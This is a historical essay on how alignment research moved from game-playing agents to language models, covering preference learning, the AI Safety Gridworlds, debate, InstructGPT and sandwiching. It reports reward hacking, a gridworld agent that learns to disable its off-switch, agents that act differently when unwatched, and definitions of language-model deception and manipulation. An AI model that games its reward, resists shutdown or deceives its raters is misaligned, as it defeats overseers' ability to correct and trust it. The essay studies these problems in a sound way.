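If the person picks A in the example, training slightly widens the gap between the totals. If the person picks B, training narrows the gap, and by a larger amount, because the model had favoured A. The person doesn't mark which moments in a clip mattered, so the model has to learn this from many comparisons, as the kinds of moment that people like keep appearing in the clips they choose.

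People sometimes press the wrong key. As the last row of the table shows, one such slip on an obvious pair would produce a large loss, which would distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption caps the prediction at 95% and reduces the loss of 5.01 to about 2.9.

The whole system runs as a loop:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
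2. The system cuts clips from this behaviour and sends pairs of them to a person. It trains several reward models at once and prefers the pairs on which they disagree most.
3. The reward models train on all the recent comparisons, and the agent receives their updated average.

All three steps run at the same time. This matters because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and a reward model trained only on early clips has no data on the situations the agent reaches later. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely. This was reward hacking of the kind Amodei and colleagues had described, and the reward being hacked was a model of human judgement.

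### What the agents learned

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which let them compare the result with ordinary training on that reward. They hid the reward from the agent. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, since either could have revealed the task.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary training. With 1,400 comparisons generated by a program from the true reward, the agents did slightly better than with the reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward made learning easier by giving credit for the steps that usually lead to success. Depending on the task, a human's comparison was between half as useful as the program's and equally useful.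 On a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because the humans had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues used seven games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. With labels from the program, the agents came close to the results of ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, and did so more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but never caught up. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on the program's labels, or slightly worse. On Qbert, however, the agent trained on human labels could not finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true score.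 An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom sees any reward, but people gave the agent credit for getting closer to overtaking.

The backflip is the better-known result, and it is closer to the method's purpose because no reward for it existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the flip. Another robot learned from 800 comparisons to run on one leg. A car in Enduro learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the traffic, though changes in the background interfered with this.

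All this took little human time or money. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the experiments with human labels took between half an hour and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and labelling about $36 at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of labels further would save little.

The results warrant caution. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single training run. The researchers, not hired contractors, gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours. In the benchmark tasks, the contractors had written guidance on what to prefer, so those tests show that the method can teach an agent a known goal through human judgements, but not that it can discover what people want. Everything that mattered was visible in a two-second clip, so the experiments did not test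 Christiano's worry about plans that look good to a rater but are not.

The idea wasn't new either. Christiano and colleagues cite about a decade of work on learning from ratings and comparisons, and they credit Riad Akrour's group with the same basic approach in 2012, on problems with at most four moving parts. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks. They also described their method as a special case of the Berkeley game, in which the human's only move is to state a preference. So in 2017 alignment researchers adopted an existing machine-learning technique, which OpenAI researchers later applied to text.

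### The shutdown button in a small grid

Researchers also began to run experiments on problems first studied in theory. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute asked when a learning agent would come to resist interruption. This depends on the algorithm. Some methods, such as Q-learning, estimate how good an action would be if the agent chose well afterwards, so occasional interruptions do not distort what they learn. Others learn from what actually happened, including the interruptions, and can learn to avoid them. The Future of Life Institute (2016) described their paper and *Concrete Problems* as part of industry laboratories' growing interest in safety.

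In November 2017 eight researchers at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which turned this problem and seven others into small computer games. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a board of at most ten squares by ten. It usually earns a reward of 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step. Each game also has a second score, hidden from the agent, which measures what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem when the two scores differ, because the designers have left something out of the reward, and a robustness problem when the scores are the same but the agent still has trouble.

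In the off-switch game, the direct route passes through a square that stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the game ends after 100 steps. A detour takes the agent over a button that disables the interruption. If the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour 13, the direct route earns 43 when the agent isn't stopped and −100 when it is, an average of −28.5. The detour always earns 37, so an agent trained on the visible reward should learn to disable its off-switch. The hidden score counts only the games in which the agent was not stopped, so it favors the direct route, 43 to 37. Soares and colleagues had studied the same button problem with utility functions, and the off-switch game made it a program that anyone with a computer can run.

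Another game tests for side effects. A box blocks the agent's way, and taking the shortest path means pushing it into a corner it can't be moved out of. Pushing it there takes 10 points off the hidden score. A third game tests whether the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. A supervisor is present half the time and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. Leike and colleagues compared such behavior to that of the diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

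Leike and colleagues tried two recent deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well. Both did badly on the hidden score in the specification problems and struggled to reach the best possible score in the robustness problems. The first failure was no surprise, since neither algorithm could find out what the designers had left out of the reward. Leike and colleagues conceded that the test could seem unfair, but argued that real designers will leave things out too. The games were more useful as a shared set of tests than for what they showed about A2C or Rainbow, and people still use them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to the gridworlds with agents built on language models.

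### What became of MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI announced its list of machine-learning problems in May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* appeared, and the two lists came out of overlapping conversations. MIRI credited Christiano and Yudkowsky with many of the initial ideas and thanked Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt for discussion. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) organised MIRI's eight problems around the difficulty of choosing the right objective and the difficulty of avoiding harm when the objective is slightly wrong.

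Several of MIRI's problems match items on the Google list. Both lists include side effects, and MIRI's "informed oversight" is close to Google's "scalable oversight". In MIRI's example, a system that writes stories also has to report anything its judge would need to know, such as whether it copied the plot. Other MIRI problems have no close counterpart on the Google list. A system with "conservative concepts" that learned from a hundred burritos would make more like them, rather than absurdly small ones that technically count as burritos and cost less. A "mild optimiser" would stop trying once it had done a job reasonably well.

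According to MIRI, agent foundations started with the long-term problems that people understood least, because they would need the most work, while *Concrete Problems* started with the long-term problems that applied best to existing systems, because other AI researchers could take them up most easily. MIRI's new agenda fell between the two.

Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning agenda, and her co-author Patrick LaVictoire had left by July 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which also reported four new full-time researchers and a change in priorities. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says the institute reduced its work on the agenda because it found it "less obviously tractable" than its other research, while work on agent foundations continued. MIRI rated its own progress each year on a scale of 1 to 5. On the problem of trusting a successor,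 it had predicted a 1 for 2017 and gave itself a 4.

Funding for the theorists was also growing. MIRI raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* recommended another $3.75 million over three years.

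MIRI returned to theory after trying machine learning, but it also took on more experimental work. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017), MIRI reported that its senior staff now expected human-level AI sooner, partly because AlphaGo suggested that developers could scale up existing techniques with surprisingly few obstacles. MIRI therefore gave more weight to futures in which advanced AI resembles present-day machine learning. It began hiring software engineers to test safety ideas and started new projects that relied far more on programming and experiments. It also decided to keep much of this work private to avoid speeding up AI development.

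MIRI's public record from these years is therefore a poor guide to what its staff were doing. Partly because of this policy, MIRI expected to publish fewer new results in 2017 than in the two years before. Its theory staff and budget grew, but outsiders cannot tell whether it produced more theory.

### How strong is the case for 2017?

Experiments followed the programme quickly, which is the best evidence for the early date. Four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* appear among the gridworlds. The fifth, scalable oversight, was too hard to express as a grid, but Christiano and colleagues had already worked on it with their reward model. Within 17 months of the publication of *Concrete Problems*, researchers had studied every problem on its list in deep RL agents, and had a method for one of them that worked on some of the most capable systems of the time.

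None of this depended on language models. Amodei and colleagues chose RL agents and systems trained on labelled examples as their cases, and mentioned a language model only in passing, as something that might produce offensive text. AlphaGo and the Atari results are much more plausible causes of alignment researchers' turn to machine learning than GPT-3 or ChatGPT, which were released after the experiments of 2017. MIRI named AlphaGo as one cause.

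The companies had also begun to hire for this work. AI Impacts reported that several key researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI during 2016. Amodei had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI by August of that year, when the Future of Life Institute (2016) interviewed him. After *Concrete Problems* came out, MIRI's staff spent less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on building ties with the people they knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

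But there were very few of them. Only 15 people wrote *Concrete Problems*, the preferences paper and the gridworlds paper, and five of them worked on more than one. At the end of 2016, by AI Impacts' rough estimate, OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of about one full-time safety researcher, and most of DeepMind's small team had only just arrived. AI Impacts also urged the field to find senior researchers to carry the *Concrete Problems* agenda forward, which suggests it had too few. By 2022 there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

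A group this small could have been an exception. Wider adoption of its methods would have been evidence of a general change, but by December 2017 there had been little time for that. The preferences paper was six months old, and the gridworlds had been out for a few weeks. Leike and colleagues wrote that the field "still lacks a general consensus on its research problems", and they cited both of MIRI's agendas and *Concrete Problems* as recent attempts to supply one.

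The early date is therefore right for the company teams, which had a programme, a method and salaries before the end of 2017. It is too early for the field as a whole, because the largest technical group was still mainly doing theory and had more money for it than ever. Newcomers did have more choice, however. In 2014, someone who wanted to work full-time on alignment had little to join except MIRI's mathematical research. By the end of 2017, they could also download the gridworlds, train an agent that disabled its own off-switch, and try to fix that behaviour.

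## How did learning from human preferences move from game-playing agents to language models?

The 2017 experiments worked because people could see whether a simulated robot had done a backflip. Alignment researchers also wanted to supervise AI systems on tasks that nobody can judge by looking, such as setting economic policy or protecting a large computer network. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for doing this. All three would eventually need machines that could exchange ideas with people, so alignment researchers had a reason to work on language before GPT-3 existed.

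### Three ways to supervise a stronger system

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the AI, and combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first its answers are random, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. It soon becomes a useful assistant on slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. In tests on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, a short program took the person's place. The AI needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The tests could not show whether people can split real problems this way. The researchers expected that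 imitating the person on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs answer a question and take turns making short arguments, after which a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge cannot count them. The debater must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half, which is then split the same way. After about 20 halvings, the debaters disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

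Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but the dialogue systems of 2018 were too weak, so they used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Researchers later ran debates in ordinary language between language models, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the models to win made the judge more accurate.

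Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out DeepMind's proposal, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People train an agent with a reward model, as in 2017, and that agent helps them evaluate the next one, which takes on a harder task. For instance, an agent that checks references might help people train one that writes research reports. The proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues conceded that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, but thought it would hold if the agent also had to explain its answer.

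Christiano told Filan in 2021 that all three proposals rely on breaking a task into pieces that people can handle, though he noted that some questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, can't be answered this way. The pieces are subquestions, arguments and assessments, which people normally put into words, so a system that could only move a robot's joints could not be used for these proposals.

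### GPT-2 and the smart copiers

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published the first of OpenAI's experiments on text, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their safety reason for the work was that the 2018 proposals all require people and machines to communicate. They used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million weights.

Writing fits into reinforcement learning quite easily. The text so far is the observation, the next word or word fragment is the action, and the reward arrives once, when the text is complete. Instead of two video clips, people saw four possible texts and picked the best. The formula from 2017 extends to four options. If the reward model scores the texts 2, 1, 0 and 0, its predicted probability that the person picks the first is

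exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 12.11 = 61%

Some of the tasks required the model to continue a passage from a book in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and 5,000 comparisons were enough to train it for each. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

Summarising took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. People preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own 96% of the time, which was suspiciously high. The model had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, skipping greetings and other preamble. People slightly preferred the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences.

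Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. In samples of 30, Ziegler and colleagues found 26 accurate Reddit summaries and 29 accurate news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they wanted a model that could summarise in its own words. They had told the labellers, the contractors who compared the texts, to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences to check accuracy quickly. If so, the reward model had learned this shortcut as well as the labellers' preferences.

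### A penalty for drifting

The agents of 2017 began training with no skills, but GPT-2 could already write fluent English, and reinforcement learning could ruin that ability. In one test, the reward was a score for positive sentiment from a program trained on real product reviews. Without any constraint, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". These strings scored high, but the score was meaningless because they were unlike the reviews the program had learned from.

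Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log( *π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*) )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the model's text and *r* is the reward model's score. The probability that the original model would write *y* is *ρ*(*y*|*x*), and *π*(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the model in training. The logarithm is natural. The penalty for a text grows with how much likelier the text has become since training began, and *β* scales the penalty. The log term's average over the model's texts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

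The table uses three invented texts as examples. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that the original model's texts had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 5 is therefore extremely high, at five standard deviations above the average.

| Text | Score *r* | Times likelier than before | *R*, no penalty | *R*, *β* = 0.03 | *R*, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
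| Flat but natural | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheerful and natural | 2 | 20 | 2 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| Cheerful gibberish | 5 | 10³⁰ | 5 | 2.93 | −1.91 |

A text of only 24 words reaches the last ratio, 10³⁰, if each word becomes about 18 times as likely as before. The natural log of 10³⁰ is 69.1, so at *β* = 0.1 the gibberish receives a penalty of 6.91, and the cheerful, natural text has the highest total. At *β* = 0.03 the gibberish still has the highest total. In this example, the penalty prevents that only if *β* is above about 0.045. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they let *β* vary during training to keep the drift at a chosen level.

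Under this formula, perfect training would produce a model that multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(*r*/*β*), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two texts were equally likely at first and one scores 0.5 higher. At *β* = 0.1, that text becomes exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. At *β* = 0.5, it becomes only 2.7 times as likely. The penalty therefore keeps some variety in the model's writing and keeps its output close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

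A programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have led to gibberish. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while it was trained to get the lowest scores. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out when it had finished.

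The penalty came from outside alignment research. Ziegler and colleagues credit it to Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had worked on generating music and dialogue.

### Better summaries

A year later, much of the same team returned to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They used models built like GPT-3 but much smaller, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. They attributed the copying to the quality of the earlier labels. In 2019 the labels had come in continuously while the model trained, so bad ones affected it before anyone noticed. For the new study, the researchers collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

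After training with 64,832 comparisons, the smaller model wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human-written summaries. Part of the advantage came from the models learning to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The models also summarised news articles well, though they had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

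Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could trust the reward model by training a series of models with different values of the penalty *β*. With a strong penalty, a little training improved the summaries. As they weakened the penalty and the models drifted further, labellers rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher predicted scores went with lower human ratings. Like the sentiment score, the reward model was reliable only for texts similar to those it had learned from. The method also took thousands of hours of labellers' time and, for the larger model, about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

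### InstructGPT

OpenAI next applied learning from human preferences to GPT-3 itself. It was selling access to the model, and customers made all kinds of requests, but a model that predicts web text does not necessarily do what it is asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights and called them InstructGPT.

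To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers began with about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from a team of about 40 labellers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers the labellers had written. For 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model learned from between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

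Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. That GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, and the result also held when the researchers gave it a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. *What just happened?* describes the losing model as one already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues did train such a model, but they used it as a common opponent for scoring all the others. The difference matters for the later dispute over what RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. The small InstructGPT had learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, and plain GPT-3 from neither, so the result doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed. Comparing all the models does suggest that each helped, since labellers ranked them, from lowest to highest, as plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a good prompt, the models trained on demonstrations,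 and those that had also had reinforcement learning.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the example prompt 71% of the time. On tasks that required keeping to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning run used less than 2% of the computing power needed to pretrain GPT-3.

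InstructGPT still made mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and suggested several reasons. It also hedged on simple questions, probably because the researchers had told labellers to reward humility. Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard tests, such as translation from French, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They reversed most of it by mixing pretraining text into the process. They thought the greatest limitation was perhaps that InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

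### What carried over

The language projects kept both the comparison loss and the reinforcement-learning step. All three used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a deep RL algorithm that John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had published with colleagues in 2017. Several people worked on both the game-playing and language projects, and Christiano was an author of all four papers.

| Project | What people compared | Where reinforcement learning started | Drift measured from | Authors from the 2017 paper |
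|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots, 2017 | Two video clips | An untrained network | No penalty | All six |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Four texts | A pretrained model | The starting model | Christiano, Amodei, Tom Brown |
| Summaries, 2020 | Two summaries | A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries | The starting model | Christiano, Amodei |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Four to nine answers | GPT-3 fine-tuned on labellers' answers | The starting model | Christiano, Jan Leike |

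The new elements were the pretrained starting point and the penalty for drifting away from it. The penalty depends on pretraining, because a model must have learned something before drifting can lose it. Together they changed what reinforcement learning was used for. In 2017, agents had to learn everything through reinforcement learning, including how to stand up. By 2022, it was used to adjust a model that could already write, translate and program, so that the model would use those abilities as people wished.

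This method moved gradually from agents to text, starting in 2019, the year before GPT-3. By the time GPT-3 appeared, the team already had the idea of training language models from human comparisons and the main parts of the technique. GPT-3 was a much better model, and its customers provided realistic requests to train on. Others were working along similar lines. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier studies that used human ratings to train translation and dialogue systems, and a separate group learned a reward for summaries from human ratings, also in 2019.

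Ouyang and colleagues saw a larger break between their own work and everything before it. They described earlier alignment research as rather abstract and gave three kinds of example: theoretical results such as the shutdown-button paper, small artificial worlds such as the gridworlds, and models trained on public collections of text, including their own team's summarization models. They considered it new to test alignment techniques on a product with customers, and by that standard neither 2017 nor 2019 was the turning point.

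*What just happened?* questions whether the purpose carried over along with the method. It suggests that the engineering soon lost its connection to the 2018 proposals, and that someone who cared only about more capable AI, and saw far enough ahead, would have done much the same work. The papers still give oversight of stronger systems as a goal, and in 2021 OpenAI used human feedback to train models to summarise whole books, a task that is hard for people to check directly. But InstructGPT tested the method on tasks that labellers could mostly judge for themselves, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people.

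### DeepMind's slower route

All three language papers came from OpenAI, so they show how one team's work developed, not the whole field's. Of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, Christiano, Amodei and Brown, at OpenAI, moved to text. Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, at DeepMind, stayed with agents for longer. In 2018 they proposed recursive reward modelling in the terms of deep RL, treating almost any valuable computer work as something an agent could learn to do with a mouse and keyboard.

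According to *What just happened?*, whose author joined DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently founded a team there to work on human-level AI. The team trained agents to control characters in simulated worlds, and for a while it was building a huge one called Gaia, where agents were meant to become intelligent by hunting and eating each other. The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about human-level AI believed it would need a body, if only a virtual one. In 2019, Leike, Martic and the author did some of DeepMind's work on characters that followed instructions, partly with human feedback. They used the 2017 method, and the instructions were in language, but people were still judging an agent's behaviour.

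DeepMind paid relatively little attention to GPT-2. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought language had limited value without experience of the physical world. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate and the GPT-2 experiments, left OpenAI for DeepMind and disagreed, arguing that people have that experience and have put what they learned from it into words. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot fine-tuned with RLHF. Hassabis recalled expecting it to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy".

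This account relies on one participant's memory and a journalist's interviews, and its author is harshly critical of the companies. If it is right, DeepMind turned to language models in the year GPT-3 was released, but the release was not the only reason. Irving already knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and he had told his new colleagues that they were falling behind. Leike moved in the other direction, from DeepMind to OpenAI, in 2021. He took over the language-model alignment team that Christiano had led and became one of the two team leaders on the InstructGPT paper.

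## What did GPT-3 change?

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, eight months after its researchers published their first experiments on training a language model from human preferences. ChatGPT followed two and a half years later. If a language model caused alignment researchers to turn to machine learning, GPT-3 is the earliest plausible one, because few people outside one OpenAI team had worked on aligning language models before it.

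### One model for many tasks

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) otherwise describes a fairly direct enlargement of GPT-2, trained for longer on more text. The new result was about prompting. Developers had usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples of each task. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100.

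On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. No fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory had done better. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without any examples. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller models as well and found that examples in the prompt often helped the larger models more.

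GPT-3 made alignment experiments much more flexible. To give an agent a new task in the gridworlds, a researcher had to program a new game and train the agent on it. GPT-3 could attempt a new task as soon as someone described it, including tasks like giving advice, for which nobody can write a scoring rule.

### Ability that users could not reach

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text, which is different from training it to help. Suppose that 10% of online replies to someone describing certain symptoms say what a good doctor would say. A perfect predictor of those replies would need medical knowledge to give the doctor's answer 10% of the time, but it would give a worse answer the other 90%, and more training in prediction would not change that.

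Users noticed this gap almost at once. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) recount in *Alignment of Language Agents* that Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, and GPT-3 replied that they were "the ideas of a sleep furiously". Arram Sabeti then showed that GPT-3 could answer the same question sensibly when the prompt included examples of how to respond to nonsense. GPT-3 therefore had some ability to tell sense from nonsense but did not use it by default. This method was unreliable, and many other nonsense questions still got nonsense answers.

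Before GPT-3, alignment researchers mostly had to imagine, or build toy versions of, a system that could do what people wanted but did something else. GPT-3 was a real example. This mattered to OpenAI's paying customers because the model often didn't follow their instructions, and OpenAI developed InstructGPT to try to fix this.

### Practising on models that know more than their users

In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed research on the gap between the advice GPT-3 could give and the advice it gave (*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra 2021). She wrote that GPT-3 had absorbed so much about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but that it tended to imitate those strangers. She asked how people could get the model's best medical advice when it had more medical information than they did, and how they could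 tell whether they had succeeded.

Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it could outperform some group of people at some task. She was interested only in what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving health advice, which have no automatic score. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but Go isn't a fuzzy task. A program can tell who won, so training already brings out the model's full ability.

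Cotra's main suggestion was "sandwiching", in which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, researchers could first fine-tune a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both languages. They would then try to train an equally good translator with feedback from people fluent in only one. These people might divide the work into small pieces or have other models explain difficult passages to them. Researchers would check the result by comparing this translator with the one trained by the bilingual group. Cotra hoped that a method that worked across several tasks and levels of expertise would keep working once a model surpassed every expert and no such check was possible.

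Readers disagreed about how hard this would be. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one worried that it would be too easy, since researchers could fine-tune GPT-3 on expert medical advice. Cotra's proposal ruled this out, because she wanted the experts to have no part in the second round of training. Another commenter thought the problem was very old and mostly unsolved. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, the lawyer has the opposite problem, and centuries of practice have not made the pair as good as an owner who is also a lawyer. Cotra accepted that sandwiching might require new ideas, but thought attempting it could help people find them.

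Cotra had less of an answer to the worry that an advanced system might behave well during training and turn on people later. She conceded that her projects were not designed to detect this, but hoped that weaker models would show milder forms of it first. Another objection was that companies already try to make models useful. Cotra replied that a company would pick easy tasks and the best available supervisors, while her researchers would do the reverse.

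Her post also describes the field ten months after GPT-3. She divided existing alignment research into conceptual work, experiments in gridworlds and games, and mainstream machine-learning safety, such as making networks more reliable or looking inside them. She wrote that researchers had no access to suitable models until about 2019 and had largely settled their agendas by then. One commenter objected that the kind of work she proposed was already standard, citing the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues. Cotra replied that people worried about long-term risk had spent considerably more time and money on the other kinds of research. A commenter from OpenAI wrote that the company was doing something similar, largely because of Christiano.

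Both sides were probably right, since the work was normal at OpenAI but rare elsewhere. Cotra noted that only a few organisations had such jobs. She also thought it reasonably likely that, without Christiano, nobody would have produced a human-feedback paper as good as the summarisation study for another year or so.

### Harm done with words

*Alignment of Language Agents*, by six DeepMind researchers, also appeared in March 2021. It observed that alignment researchers had mostly discussed agents that act on a person's behalf, often physically, and gave *Concrete Problems*, with its cleaning robot, as one example. It also disputed that paper's suggestion that systems that only speak or recommend have relatively little potential to cause harm.

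Their first reason for studying language was the recent progress of models such as GPT-3. They also thought that an agent that can only write is easier to control than one that can move things, and that people would find explanations in words easier to follow. Finally, companies can release software faster than physical machines, so problems with language models might appear sooner.

Kenton and colleagues then adapted older worries to text. A designer who trains a model on web pages has specified the wrong target, because the pages contain errors and prejudices. The problem may get worse when later models train on pages that earlier models wrote. The paper also defines deception for a language model, borrowing from biologists who study animal signals. A message is deceptive if a person responds to it in a way that would be appropriate if some false claim were true, and the response benefits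 the model, for example by increasing its reward in training.

For example, suppose a chatbot trained to earn high ratings tells a student that a flawed essay has no faults. The message is deceptive if the student believes it and gives a high rating, but it is only an error if the false statement earns the chatbot nothing. This definition requires no theory of what a model believes or intends, and Kenton and colleagues deliberately included white lies and silence. Their parallel definition of manipulation covers flattery, guilt and threats. They admitted that it might be too broad, since it could also cover a story with an unexpected twist.

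The paper contains no experiments, but it is evidence of a new research programme at DeepMind, much as *Concrete Problems* had been at Google Brain and OpenAI. The change was also partly one of staff, since Geoffrey Irving, one of the six people who wrote it, had come from OpenAI.

### The excuse that GPT-3 removed

Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made the strongest case for 2020. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that most alignment research concerned specialised systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was speculative. They thought that anyone who can work on a problem directly needs a good excuse not to. "Historically we had such an excuse", they wrote, because no general and highly capable AI had been available to study, but large language models had changed that.

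They set out to build an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and began with the simplest method they could think of. Two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text before every request to language models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion weights. To test the models, they wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer each model ranked higher.

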